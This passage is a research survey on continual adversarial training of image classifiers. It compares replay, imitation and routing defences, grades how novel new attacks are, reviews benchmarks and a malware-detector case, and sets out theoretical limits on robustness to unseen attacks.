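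The method chooses which images to store by checking how stable the model's predictions are. It makes several copies of each image with changed colours, changed shapes or missing patches, and counts how many copies get the most common prediction. If eight of ten copies get the same prediction, the image has an uncertainty of 0.2. The method ranks all images by uncertainty and stores a selection taken at regular intervals along the ranking, so the collection includes both typical examples and ones near the border between classes. While the model trains on the stored images, an additional loss keeps its predictions close to those of the model from the previous round.

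One CIFAR-10 experiment used five attacks that search an ℓ∞ space in different ways. Plain continual training ended with accuracies between 68% and 74% under these attacks, but only 60.52% on unaltered images. The full method raised accuracy by about three to seven points under the attacks and to 81.92% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 47.25% to 63.37%. Much of the benefit therefore came from retaining accuracy on unaltered images, which plain continual training had partly lost.

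*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) stores no old images. It keeps a copy of the previous model and makes substitutes for old data from the new attack's images. Some substitutes are the same images with random noise, rotations, cropping and erased patches. Others are blends of two images, with between 30% and 70% of each. The new model learns to give the same outputs as the old model on these substitutes while it trains on the new attack. The full loss is

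L = L_new + λ₁ · (L_noise + L_blend) + λ₂ · L_align

where L_new is the adversarial training loss on the new attack, L_noise and L_blend measure disagreement with the old model, and L_align measures how much the new model's own outputs differ between an attacked image and its noisy copy. The idea is that all altered versions of a picture lie near the original, so a disturbed version of a new attack may resemble an old one closely enough to bring out what the old model learned.

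Zhou and Hua tested sequences of two or three tasks drawn from unaltered images, PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD and FGSM search the same ℓ∞ space, yet training on PGD and then FGSM lowered PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17.14%. The new method kept it at 43.00%, close to the 42.56% from training on both attacks together. Its FGSM accuracy was 52.26%, lower than the 60.24% from plain training.

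The method was less successful when the strength of the attack changed. Plain training on changes of up to 80/255 and then on changes of up to 8/255 left the model with 10.89% accuracy under the strong attack. Imitating the old model raised this to 29.09%, while joint training reached 36.57%. The new model learns only how the old model behaves on the substitute images, and images made from a weak attack may reveal little about how the old model handled a strong one. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* raises a similar concern, that this kind of replay may fail when attacks differ greatly.

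### Storing summaries of earlier attacks

An intermediate option is to store a short description of how the network represented old attacks. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) allowed only ten images per class for each new attack, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. This limit did not apply to the first attack, because the defender can generate it for the whole training set.

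The method keeps the original classifier and adds a second model to handle attacked images. After initial training, it freezes the part of the second model that turns images into features and adjusts only the final layer. Each new attack adds a set of output classes. If the ordinary classes are numbered 0 to 9, class 3 under the second new attack is numbered 23. Dividing 23 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the ordinary class. A prediction counts as correct if this remainder matches the image's ordinary class, even if the predicted attack is wrong.

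Three additions make this workable with so few images:

- To avoid overfitting, the initial training sets aside room among the features for classes that will come later, and fills it with blends of images from different classes.
- For every class under every attack, the method stores the average of the features, called a prototype. After nine attacks on CIFAR-10, there are 90 prototypes to replay and no stored images.
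- A small separate network estimates whether an image has been altered, and weighs the outputs of the original classifier and the second model accordingly.

The longest CIFAR-10 test started with PGD and added eight more attacks. These included ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, as well as ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, and ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change. The model's average accuracy over the attacks introduced so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%. The best competing method ended at 75.3%. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed to protect weights that matter for old tasks, ended at 22.2%.

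A version with plentiful data and a separate model for each attack stayed at 95.2%, so the decline to 78.2% seems to come more from the limits on data and memory, and perhaps from sharing one set of features, than from conflict between the attacks. In a shorter test with four attacks, removing the prototypes lowered the final average from 85.3% to 78.5%, and removing the reserved space lowered it to 71.8%. Without the network that weighs the two models, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.8% to 55.9%.

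A single average can be a poor summary of attacked cat images whose features form two groups, because it may lie between the groups, where there are no cats. Wang and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian mixture instead, in a method for few-shot continual adversarial training, where each round has only a small number of attacked images. The mixture describes the features of each earlier attack and can represent several groups with different centres and spreads. The method draws artificial features from it for replay. Another loss term pushes unaltered images away from the borders between classes, so that an attack has to move them further to change their predicted class. A third balances the updates across old and new attacks. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-100, the method was more accurate than earlier continual defences on both unaltered and attacked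 images.

### Separate routes for different attacks

Replay and imitation both try to fit all attacks into one set of weights. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) avoids some of the resulting conflict by giving each attack its own way of combining shared components. It starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and leaves CLIP's weights frozen. Small trainable modules, called experts, adjust its calculations. For each attack there is a router, a single layer that picks several experts for an image and decides how much each contributes:

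output = w₁ · M₁(x) + w₂ · M₂(x) + … + wₙ · Mₙ(x)

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the experts, and w are the weights from the router, which sets most weights to zero. For each new attack, the method adds a router and leaves the old routers unchanged. The experts are shared and change during training, so after each round the method averages the parameters of the most active experts with their earlier values.

At test time, the attack type is unknown, so another network chooses the router by comparing the image's features with a learned description of each attack. To train this network, the method stores the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier attack and generates artificial examples from these statistics, much as the few-shot method does with its mixtures.

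This choice accounts for much of the method's success. One test on ImageNet-1K introduced FGSM, PGD, CW (an ℓ2 attack), AutoAttack and DeepFool in turn. Plain continual training ended with 48.22% accuracy under FGSM. Adding shared experts and routers raised this to 54.17%, adding the network that picks a router raised it to 63.91%, and training that network with artificial examples of old attacks raised it to 68.56%.

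The comparison with the 2024 method that stores 1,000 images covered three main attack sequences on ImageNet-1K. For each sequence, the table gives the range of accuracies across the attacks, then the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Attacks in sequence | Stored images: attacked | Stored images: unaltered | Routing: attacked | Routing: unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, from FGSM to DeepFool | 56.84–59.41 | 61.01 | 67.38–69.79 | 70.34 |
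| Seven, from FGSM to DIM | 54.82–57.65 | 71.52 | 60.71–64.14 | 75.92 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | 36.94–56.80 | 73.89 | 38.21–58.33 | 76.84 |

Routing was better throughout, but by only one or two points in the last sequence, where the attack space changed with every round. It also trained about 58,000 parameters, compared with 83 million for the stored-image method, and used 40% less memory during training. The paper does not compare routing with the two methods that store prototypes or imitate the previous model.

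The union accuracies reported for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sequence may be too high. For all seven defences, union accuracy exactly equals accuracy under ℓ1, the hardest of the three attacks. If these are true union accuracies, then for every defence, each image classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two. In the CIFAR-10 results of Dai and colleagues, union accuracy was nearly always lower than accuracy under the hardest attack. The published values may instead be the lowest of the three accuracies, which can be higher than the true union accuracy.

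### How hard the attackers tried

The accuracies under attack in these papers range from under 10% to over 90%. The papers use different images and measures, and they also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. Dai and colleagues computed each attack against the model they were testing. In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, the attacker knows the original classifier but not the defence, and computes every attack against the undefended classifier. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* reports only black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model.

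An attacker without full access to the model is much easier to resist. In the black-box test on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with PGD achieved 78.04% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the new method's 78.35%. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their own PGD-trained model directly, its accuracy was 45.8%, though the attack had the same ℓ∞ limit but the network was different. A high black-box score shows that a model still recognises the altered images that earlier attacks produced, but not whether an attacker who can study the updated model could find new ones in the same attack spaces.

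The routing system's accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.49%, less than two points below its accuracy on unaltered images. By contrast, the final CIFAR-10 model of Dai and colleagues fell from 87.62% on unaltered images to 36.39% under ℓ∞ attacks of the same size. The routing system's small drop suggests that AutoAttack may not have searched effectively through the whole system, including the choice of router.

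For known attacks, the best-supported finding therefore comes from direct attacks, which show that rehearsal preserves most of a model's earlier robustness in a fraction of the time that retraining takes. This evidence is uneven because Dai and colleagues tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness with the full AutoAttack but used a single twenty-step search for StAdv and ReColor. A better search within these two attack types could lower the reported accuracies.

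## Which attacks count as unseen, and how far robustness carries to them

An attack is unseen if its space extends beyond the spaces used in training, so it may be almost identical to a training attack or completely unlike any of them. Dai and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 and then attacked with changes of up to 0.51. The second attack is unseen, but a good defence should lose very little accuracy against it. A model that was never trained on warped images may lose nearly all of its accuracy on them.

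### Six grades of novelty

The table grades new attacks on a CIFAR-10 model trained with PGD against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and against StAdv.

| Grade | Example | Unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| New procedure | AutoAttack, searching the same ℓ∞ space | No |
| Greater strength | ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255 | Yes |
| Overlapping space | ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 | Yes |
| New type | Snow drawn over the picture | Yes |
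| Composition | A StAdv warp followed by an ℓ∞ change | Yes |
| Unrestricted input | A truck picture generated from nothing | The definition does not apply |

A new procedure can still expose errors. Mądry and colleagues found that a twenty-step search succeeded on images where a one-step search had failed. Those errors lie in a space the model trained on, so better training on that space could remove them. A model that classified every image in the space correctly would resist every procedure that searches it, including those not yet invented. This argument does not hold for any of the other grades.

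Raising an attack's perturbation limit allows images further from the original as well as all those allowed before, while lowering it allows no new ones. One PGD sequence in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* lowers the limit from 16/255 to 8/255, so every image allowed at the second stage was already allowed at the first.

The sets of images that two attacks can produce overlap when the attacks limit the same kind of change in different ways. On CIFAR-10, changing 254 of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 each stays within both an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so training on either attack can cover such images. Changing all 3,072 values by that much exceeds the ℓ2 limit, so training only on ℓ2 attacks does not include those images.

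A new type of attack changes something else about the image, such as the position of its pixels. The distinction between an overlapping space and a new type is partly a matter of judgement, because attack spaces normally include the unaltered image and so share at least that point.

A composition of attacks can fall outside every known space even when each step stays within its own limit. For example, an attacker could change one pixel value by 0.5, which the ℓ2 limit allows, and then by a further 8/255, which the ℓ∞ limit allows. The total change of about 0.53 exceeds both limits. The CARBEN benchmark tests compositions of ℓ∞ attacks with rotations and colour shifts of the whole image. Dai and colleagues (2023) consider these whole-image changes weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which optimise over individual pixels or colours, so good results on CARBEN may not carry over to harder compositions.

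With unrestricted inputs, the attacker does not start from an original image, so there is no distance to limit. The only condition is that people agree on what the picture shows. Kang and colleagues mention an attack that creates pictures with a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images similar to its training data. In 2019 they judged it weak and limited to simple images, which may no longer be true.

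Attacks that differ more from those used in training are not always harder to withstand. Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. It classified 50.98% of images correctly under ℓ∞, 59.36% under ℓ2 and 75.94% under "glitch", a completely different type of distortion, but only 6.34% under StAdv. An attack's difficulty also depends on the strength the tester chooses.

### What varies in published attack sequences

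Papers on continual defence often describe each attack in a sequence as new. The limits they set show how new the attacks are.

*Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2024) used eleven named attacks, all under ℓ∞ with a limit of 8/255, so they differed only in how they searched for a perturbation. The same is true of the "unknown" attacks in its test. Accuracy on those was between 73.53% and 76.37%, close to the 74.10% to 78.35% that the method reached on one of its training sequences. This shows that the model did not depend on the details of one search procedure.

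When the attack limit rose from 8/255 to 32/255, accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%. The higher limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to an eighth of the full brightness range, so such a small drop suggests that these black-box attacks were weak. Accuracy on unaltered images also changed across the three attack strengths tested, which would not happen if one fixed model had been used throughout. The models were probably trained separately for each strength, in which case the test gives little evidence of robustness to attacks stronger than those used in training.

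Research in this area often uses a sequence of FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* limits FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack to changes of at most 8/255, so these three differ only in procedure. CW and DeepFool instead look for the smallest change that fools the model. The paper gives the number of steps for each but no limit on the size of the change. With enough time and no limit, an attacker can fool any model, if necessary by turning the picture into one of another class. The reported accuracy of 68.53% under CW must therefore depend on an unstated limit, on how well the search worked or on which model it targeted.

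The seven attacks in the paper's sequence vary more than their names suggest, because they don't all allow the same perturbations. The limit is 0.05 (about 13/255) for Square Attack and 16/255 for DIM, compared with 8/255 for FGSM and PGD. BruSLeAttack changes only 0.2% of the pixels but can change each one by a large amount, so its allowed perturbations only partly overlap with those of FGSM and PGD.

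The few-shot method of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) uses the same five attacks, and a longer test adds five more. *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* gives limits only for PGD, so it is uncertain whether the other attacks are new. The supplement describes the results as promising for unseen threats, but the main comparisons use a closed attack vocabulary, meaning that the model is trained and tested on the same fixed list of attacks.

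| Source | Attacks | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Sequences of ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | Procedure |
| *Defense without Forgetting* | FGSM and PGD | Procedure |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), first test | Nine ℓ∞ attacks | Procedure |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), second test | Three ℓ∞, two ℓ2, two ℓ1, two ℓ0 | Procedure, overlapping space |
| *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing*, five attacks | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | Procedure, perhaps overlapping space |
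| *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing*, seven attacks | FGSM to DIM | Procedure, strength, overlapping space |
| *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing*, three attacks | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | Overlapping space |
| Dai and colleagues (2025) | ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor | New type, overlapping space |

Only the last sequence in the table introduces new attack types. In Wang and colleagues' (2023) second test, five of the eight added attacks use the same norm as an earlier one. The largest single drop in average accuracy, from 90.5% to 84.1%, came when CW, the first attack outside ℓ∞, was added.

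### How far robustness carries without updates

Researchers first measured transfer to unseen attacks in models trained only once, and later studied it in continual training. In 2019, Kang and colleagues designed a test suite, ImageNet-UA, to measure this transfer. It reserves six attacks for testing: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, fog, snow, Gabor noise (a pattern of wavy stripes) and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. Developers may train on anything else, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks.

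Comparing attacks fairly is difficult because a strength of 8 means different things for snow and for ℓ∞. The suite therefore uses six strengths of each attack, from barely harmful to severe, and compares the model with specialists trained on the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best specialist accuracies at those strengths)

For example, suppose a model's accuracies are 70, 55, 40, 20, 10 and 5%, which add up to 200, and the specialists' are 85, 80, 75, 65, 55 and 40%, which add up to 400. The model's score is then 100 × 200/400 = 50. The final result is the mean score over the six reserved attacks.

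Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class set of photographs. The table shows how the results changed as they raised the limit on perturbation size in ℓ∞ training.

| ℓ∞ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Mean score on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
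| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks tripled the score on the reserved attacks, but going beyond 8/255 made the model more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to all other attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not fully explain this, because one ℓ2-trained model was even less accurate on them (68.3%) and still scored 50.5 on the reserved attacks.

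Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation but barely raised the score, from 50.7 for the best ℓ2-trained model to 50.9. Models trained on a specific attack scored above 80 against it, so both scores were well below what was possible. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

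MultiRobustBench widened the comparison to 180 attacks in 2023. Like ImageNet-UA, it divides a model's accuracy under each attack by a specialist's accuracy. The highest average score among 16 models was 67.76, for a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The worst-case score uses the attack with the lowest ratio. The highest worst-case score was only 3.30, which means that even the best model by this measure had about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy on at least one attack.

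The models with the highest average scores did not have the highest worst-case scores. The three models with the highest worst-case scores had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest, with best scores of 38.48 on elastic warping and 50.35 on StAdv. In further tests, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

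In a later test, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single attack and measured their accuracy under twelve, eleven of them unseen. They compared ordinary adversarial training with several penalties, including the logit penalty used in continual robust training and a version that uses random uniform noise and takes less compute. The table shows part of the results, in per cent, with the average and union taken over all twelve attacks.

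| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered | Training attack | StAdv | Pixel | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 14.99 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | Logit | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 22.50 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| ℓ2 | Noise | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 22.57 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 20.57 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| ℓ∞ | Logit | 83.18 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 22.78 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
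| ℓ∞ | Noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 26.57 | 51.63 | 8.36 |

The best union accuracy, 8.36%, is below the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would give. That model's lowest accuracy under any single attack was 26.57%, so much of the damage came from different attacks succeeding on different images.

The model with the best union accuracy also lost the most accuracy on its training attack, falling more than ten points below the model trained without a penalty. Models with similar accuracy on a known attack can still differ widely on others. The initial model in the four-attack sequence was trained on the same ℓ2 attack as the model in the table's second row, with twice the penalty weight. Both had about 70% accuracy under ℓ2, but the heavier penalty raised StAdv accuracy from 17.44% to 48.23%.

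### What an update does to attacks still unseen

In the continual training experiment of Dai and colleagues (2025), each attack was unseen until the model was trained on it. The next table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 before and after the StAdv round, when ℓ∞ and ReColor were still unseen.

| Model | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ (unseen) | ReColor (unseen) | Union of ℓ2 and StAdv | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
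| Before update, no penalty | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | – | 1.24 |
| Newest only | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 | 5.87 |
| Worst case | 57.07 | 58.67 | 12.51 | 49.03 | 51.32 | 12.36 |
| Sampling by error | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 | 13.80 |
| Before update, penalty | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | – | 31.27 |
| Newest only, penalty | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 | 21.14 |
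| Sampling by error, penalty | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 15.29 |

The model in the last row had the best union accuracy on the two known attacks, 55.83%. Before the update, its union accuracy on them could not have exceeded 48.23%, its accuracy under StAdv alone, so the update succeeded by the developer's own measure. But union accuracy over all four attacks fell by about half, from 31.27% to 15.29%. Almost all of the errors after the update came from ℓ∞, where accuracy fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. ReColor accuracy fell by only about two points.

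If researchers had published the ℓ∞ attack the day after this update, the model's error over the known attacks would have risen to about 0.85. Under the definition of continual adaptive robustness, the developer would have needed a δ_unknown at least that high. With the original model, the error under ℓ∞ alone would have been 0.66. Training on StAdv therefore left the developer less prepared for the next attack on the list.

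The updated models that kept more ℓ2 accuracy were also more accurate under both unseen attacks, and all five models rank in the same order on the three attacks. Five models from one experiment are weak evidence for a general rule, and the two with the penalty started ahead. The pattern makes sense for ℓ∞, though, because its space overlaps with that of ℓ2, so an update that damages robustness to one is likely to damage robustness to the other. Even the model that retained the most ℓ2 accuracy lost more than twelve points under ℓ∞ after the update.

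In the next round, training on ℓ∞ instead raised accuracy under the still unseen ReColor attack for four of the five methods, by about 9 to 21 points. With sampling and the penalty, accuracy rose from 63.31% to 72.16%. Ten passes of training on ReColor itself then added only 0.19 points.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* also reports tests on new attack types on ImageNet-1K. The models were trained on the five-attack sequence from FGSM to DeepFool, then tested against fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping and JPEG attacks.

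| Method | Unaltered | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 60.12 | 40.24 | 21.37 | 41.87 | 48.14 | 48.56 |
| RIFT | 62.55 | 44.59 | 32.59 | 47.37 | 57.37 | 53.46 |
| AFD | 66.18 | 45.36 | 39.25 | 48.67 | 50.66 | 55.48 |
| Stored images | 61.01 | 44.13 | 35.79 | 49.17 | 51.32 | 58.72 |
| Routing | 70.34 | 47.49 | 48.31 | 53.49 | 60.45 | 59.36 |

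Routing did best on every known and unseen attack. Among the other methods, results on known attacks predicted results on unseen ones poorly. Two of these methods, AFD and RIFT, are adversarial training methods that the experimenters fine-tuned on the attack sequence. The stored-image method beat AFD on all five known attacks, but AFD did better under fog and snow. The stored-image method also beat RIFT on every known attack, by 5 to 13 points, but RIFT did better by 6 points under elastic warping.

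Routing also had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, which probably explains part of its lead. For example, it beat the stored-image method by 9.33 points on unaltered images but by only 3.36 points under fog. The attacks may also have failed to search effectively through the choice of router. The paper gives no union accuracy for the five unseen attacks, and in the twelve-attack test, union accuracy was far lower than accuracy against any single attack.

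### Two families of attack on malware detectors

The gap between attack types can be even wider outside image recognition. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image as malicious or harmless. Its developers update it every month with 500 newly labelled programs to keep up with new malware.

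The researchers attacked the detector in two ways. PGD slightly changes every pixel of the image. MalGuise edits the program itself, rerouting some of its internal calls through an added section of code that contains instructions with no effect. The program still works, but its image changes in a few places. The researchers trained versions of the detector against each attack and tested every version against both, over five monthly updates.

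Before adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 100% of the malware that the detector would otherwise have caught, and MalGuise on 13% on average. Training against the matching attack reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% for PGD and about 3–5% for MalGuise. Training against the other attack gave no reliable protection. PGD still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise. At two of the three alarm thresholds, most detectors trained on PGD were about as vulnerable to MalGuise as the original detector, or more so.

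MalGuise had little success even against the original detector, which left little room for improvement. PGD changes the image without ensuring that a working program could produce it, so its 100% success rate may overstate what a malware author could do. Even with these caveats, the results don't support the idea that robustness transfers, because the detectors trained on MalGuise gained no robustness against PGD.

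Li and colleagues also tested a known type of attack at greater strength. They trained some detectors on PGD changes of up to 2/255 and attacked them with changes of up to 8/255. Detectors trained with the most robust variant missed a few per cent of the malware at 2/255, but an average of 70% at 8/255 with the loosest alarm threshold. Detectors trained with the same variant at 8/255 missed 9%. Because the attack type was already known, the developer could have prepared for the stronger version by training on it.

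### The case that new attacks recombine old ones

A more hopeful view is that attackers have a limited number of techniques. If most new attacks recombine old ones, a model trained on enough attacks will eventually face few that are truly new to it, and retaining robustness to old attacks will matter a great deal because future attacks will reuse parts of them. Parts of several defences fit this view. *Defense without Forgetting* trains on blends of images partly to prepare the model for unfamiliar features in later attacks, and the routing method combines shared experts differently for each attack.

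On this view, accuracy on unseen attacks should rise with the number of known attacks and then level off. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by holding back four attacks (DIM, NIM, VNIM and VMIM) while their CIFAR-10 model learned others. Average accuracy on the four rose from 71.9% after the model learned PGD alone to 77.0% after it learned four more attacks. They then constructed artificial attacks to extend the sequence.

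| Artificial attacks learned | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the four unseen attacks (%) | 71.9 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 88.8 |

Learning many attacks produced a clear and large gain in robustness. The researchers suggest that a model could eventually resist new attacks without further updates. But the four held-back attacks and the initial PGD attack are all ℓ∞ attacks, and the researchers attribute the gain to similarities among attacks with the same norm. The attacks also targeted the undefended classifier. This experiment tests new procedures, the mildest grade of novelty.

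After 40 attacks, the model still misclassified about 11% of the altered images, and the last ten attacks had brought almost no improvement. Such a plateau can mean that the model has learned everything it needs, or that training on more attacks of the same kind no longer improves it. Attacks of a new type would distinguish between these explanations.

The sequence from ℓ2 to ReColor is a small test of whether robustness carries across attack types, and the results are mixed. Training on ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ gave the model nearly all the robustness to ReColor's colour shifts that it would ever get, as the hopeful view predicts. The ℓ∞ result did not fit that view, because accuracy under ℓ∞ fell when the model learned StAdv, even though the ℓ∞ space overlaps with that of ℓ2, which the model had already learned.

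A model that resists two attacks separately may still fail on their combination, so remaining robust to every component attack would not by itself be enough to protect against recombined attacks. Developers can test whether robustness carries over by training a model on the component attacks and then attacking it with the combination, which they can build from those same attacks.

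## Why no training covers every unseen attack, and what the known bounds assume

Experiments can measure robustness to particular unseen attacks, but a guarantee would have to hold for attacks that nobody has tested. No training method can guarantee robustness to every possible attack if it learns only from the data and the known attacks and the model has to answer every input. Researchers have proved several weaker guarantees, each of which relaxes one of these conditions.

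### The negative argument

The argument has three premises:

- The model depends only on its training data and the known attacks.
- The attacker may use any attack space.
- The model must give an answer on every input.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) observe that a learner cannot succeed when all three conditions hold. One of their examples has two equally common inputs on the number line, −3 with the label 1 and 3 with the label 0. The classifier uses a threshold t and outputs 1 for every number up to t and 0 for every number above it.

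Suppose the developer knows one attack, which can move either input by up to 0.5. Any threshold from −2.5 to just below 2.5 resists it perfectly. A stronger attack then appears, which could take either of two forms:

| Form of the new attack | −3 can reach | 3 can reach | Safe thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves −3 by up to 5 and 3 by up to 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | From 2 to just below 2.5 |
| Moves −3 by up to 0.5 and 3 by up to 5 | −2.5 | −2 | From −2.5 to just below −2 |

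Both forms are consistent with everything the developer knew. Every threshold fails on at least half of the inputs under one form or the other, which is no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

The same reasoning applies to any trained classifier with K equally common classes. For each class, a new attack can turn every image into one input that lies outside all the known attack spaces and that the model assigns to a different class. The model then misclassifies every image. At most one class can lack such an input, and only if the model assigns everything outside the known spaces to that class. The error is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, or 90% with ten classes, which is no better than random guessing. An error bound that covers all attack spaces cannot be lower than this.

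An attack that turns every cat into one particular picture may seem unfair, because that picture may not show a cat. A fairer rule would allow only changes that don't alter the label people would give. A classifier that agreed with people on every possible picture would resist all such attacks, and the argument does not rule out such a classifier. But the training data and known attacks cover only a small part of all possible pictures, so a developer cannot use them to establish whether a model agrees with people on the rest. In the number-line example, a safe threshold exists for each form of the attack, but the developer cannot tell which one to choose.

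Continual training does not change this. Better retention lowers the error on the attack spaces in the defender's knowledge set, but it adds no information about inputs outside them.

Every positive result drops at least one of these premises. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) drops the first by giving the learner some form of access to the true attack space. Lechner and colleagues also drop the third by letting the model refuse to answer altered inputs, and they prove that for some classes of predictors, such a model can handle every attack space. The other results below restrict the attacker or assume something about how a new attack affects the model.

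### Perfect retention without protection

A model can retain its defenses against every known attack and still have no protection against a new one. For example, suppose a classifier with two input features computes a single logit, h(x) = x₂, and outputs "cat" if the logit is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (1, 1) is a cat, and its logit is 1.

Suppose attack A moves x₁ by up to 1, and a later attack B moves x₁ by up to 3. Neither affects the logit, so the classifier outputs "cat" under both. After the developer updates the model against B, its accuracy under A is unchanged, so retention is perfect. Continual robust training penalizes logit movement, and this penalty is zero for both attacks.

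Attack C then lowers x₂ by 1.5, so the logit falls from 1 to −0.5 and the answer changes to "dog". Training against more attacks on x₁ would not have changed this result.

Training on A and B encourages weakness to C, because ignoring x₁ is the simplest way to resist A and B. A classifier that used h(x) = x₁ instead would resist C, but B could move its logit from 1 to −2.

### Attacks that exclude each other

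Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types mutually exclusive if every classifier's average error under the two is at least 1 divided by the number of classes. With two classes, the average is at least 50%, so a classifier with 5% error under one attack has at least 95% under the other.

They prove that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks are mutually exclusive on their artificial data set with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η is small. The ℓ∞ attack may change every feature by up to 2η, and the ℓ1 attack may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2.

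For example, suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100. The table compares a classifier that uses only the strong feature with one that uses only this sum.

| Classifier uses | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under ℓ∞ | Error under ℓ1 |
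|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |

The ℓ1 attack can use its whole budget to move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can change the sum by only 2. The ℓ∞ attack can change the sum by 400 but the strong feature by only 0.04.

No classifier can avoid this conflict, because the two attacks can make inputs from opposite classes look the same. The ℓ∞ attack can lower every weak feature of the +1 inputs by 2η, so that their means become −η, and the ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature of the −1 inputs. The two groups then have identical distributions, with a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features with mean −η. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%. Swapping the classes gives the same result, and averaging over both classes gives the 50% limit.

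If ℓ∞ is the known attack and ℓ1 is unseen, retaining robustness to ℓ∞ does harm on this data set, because a model that keeps its ℓ∞ error at 5% must have at least 95% error under ℓ1. Keeping a separate classifier for each attack may not help either, since Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two such classifiers may resist neither attack.

The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several attacks usually led to 5–10% additional error compared with training against each one alone. They caution that their artificial data are much simpler than real data.

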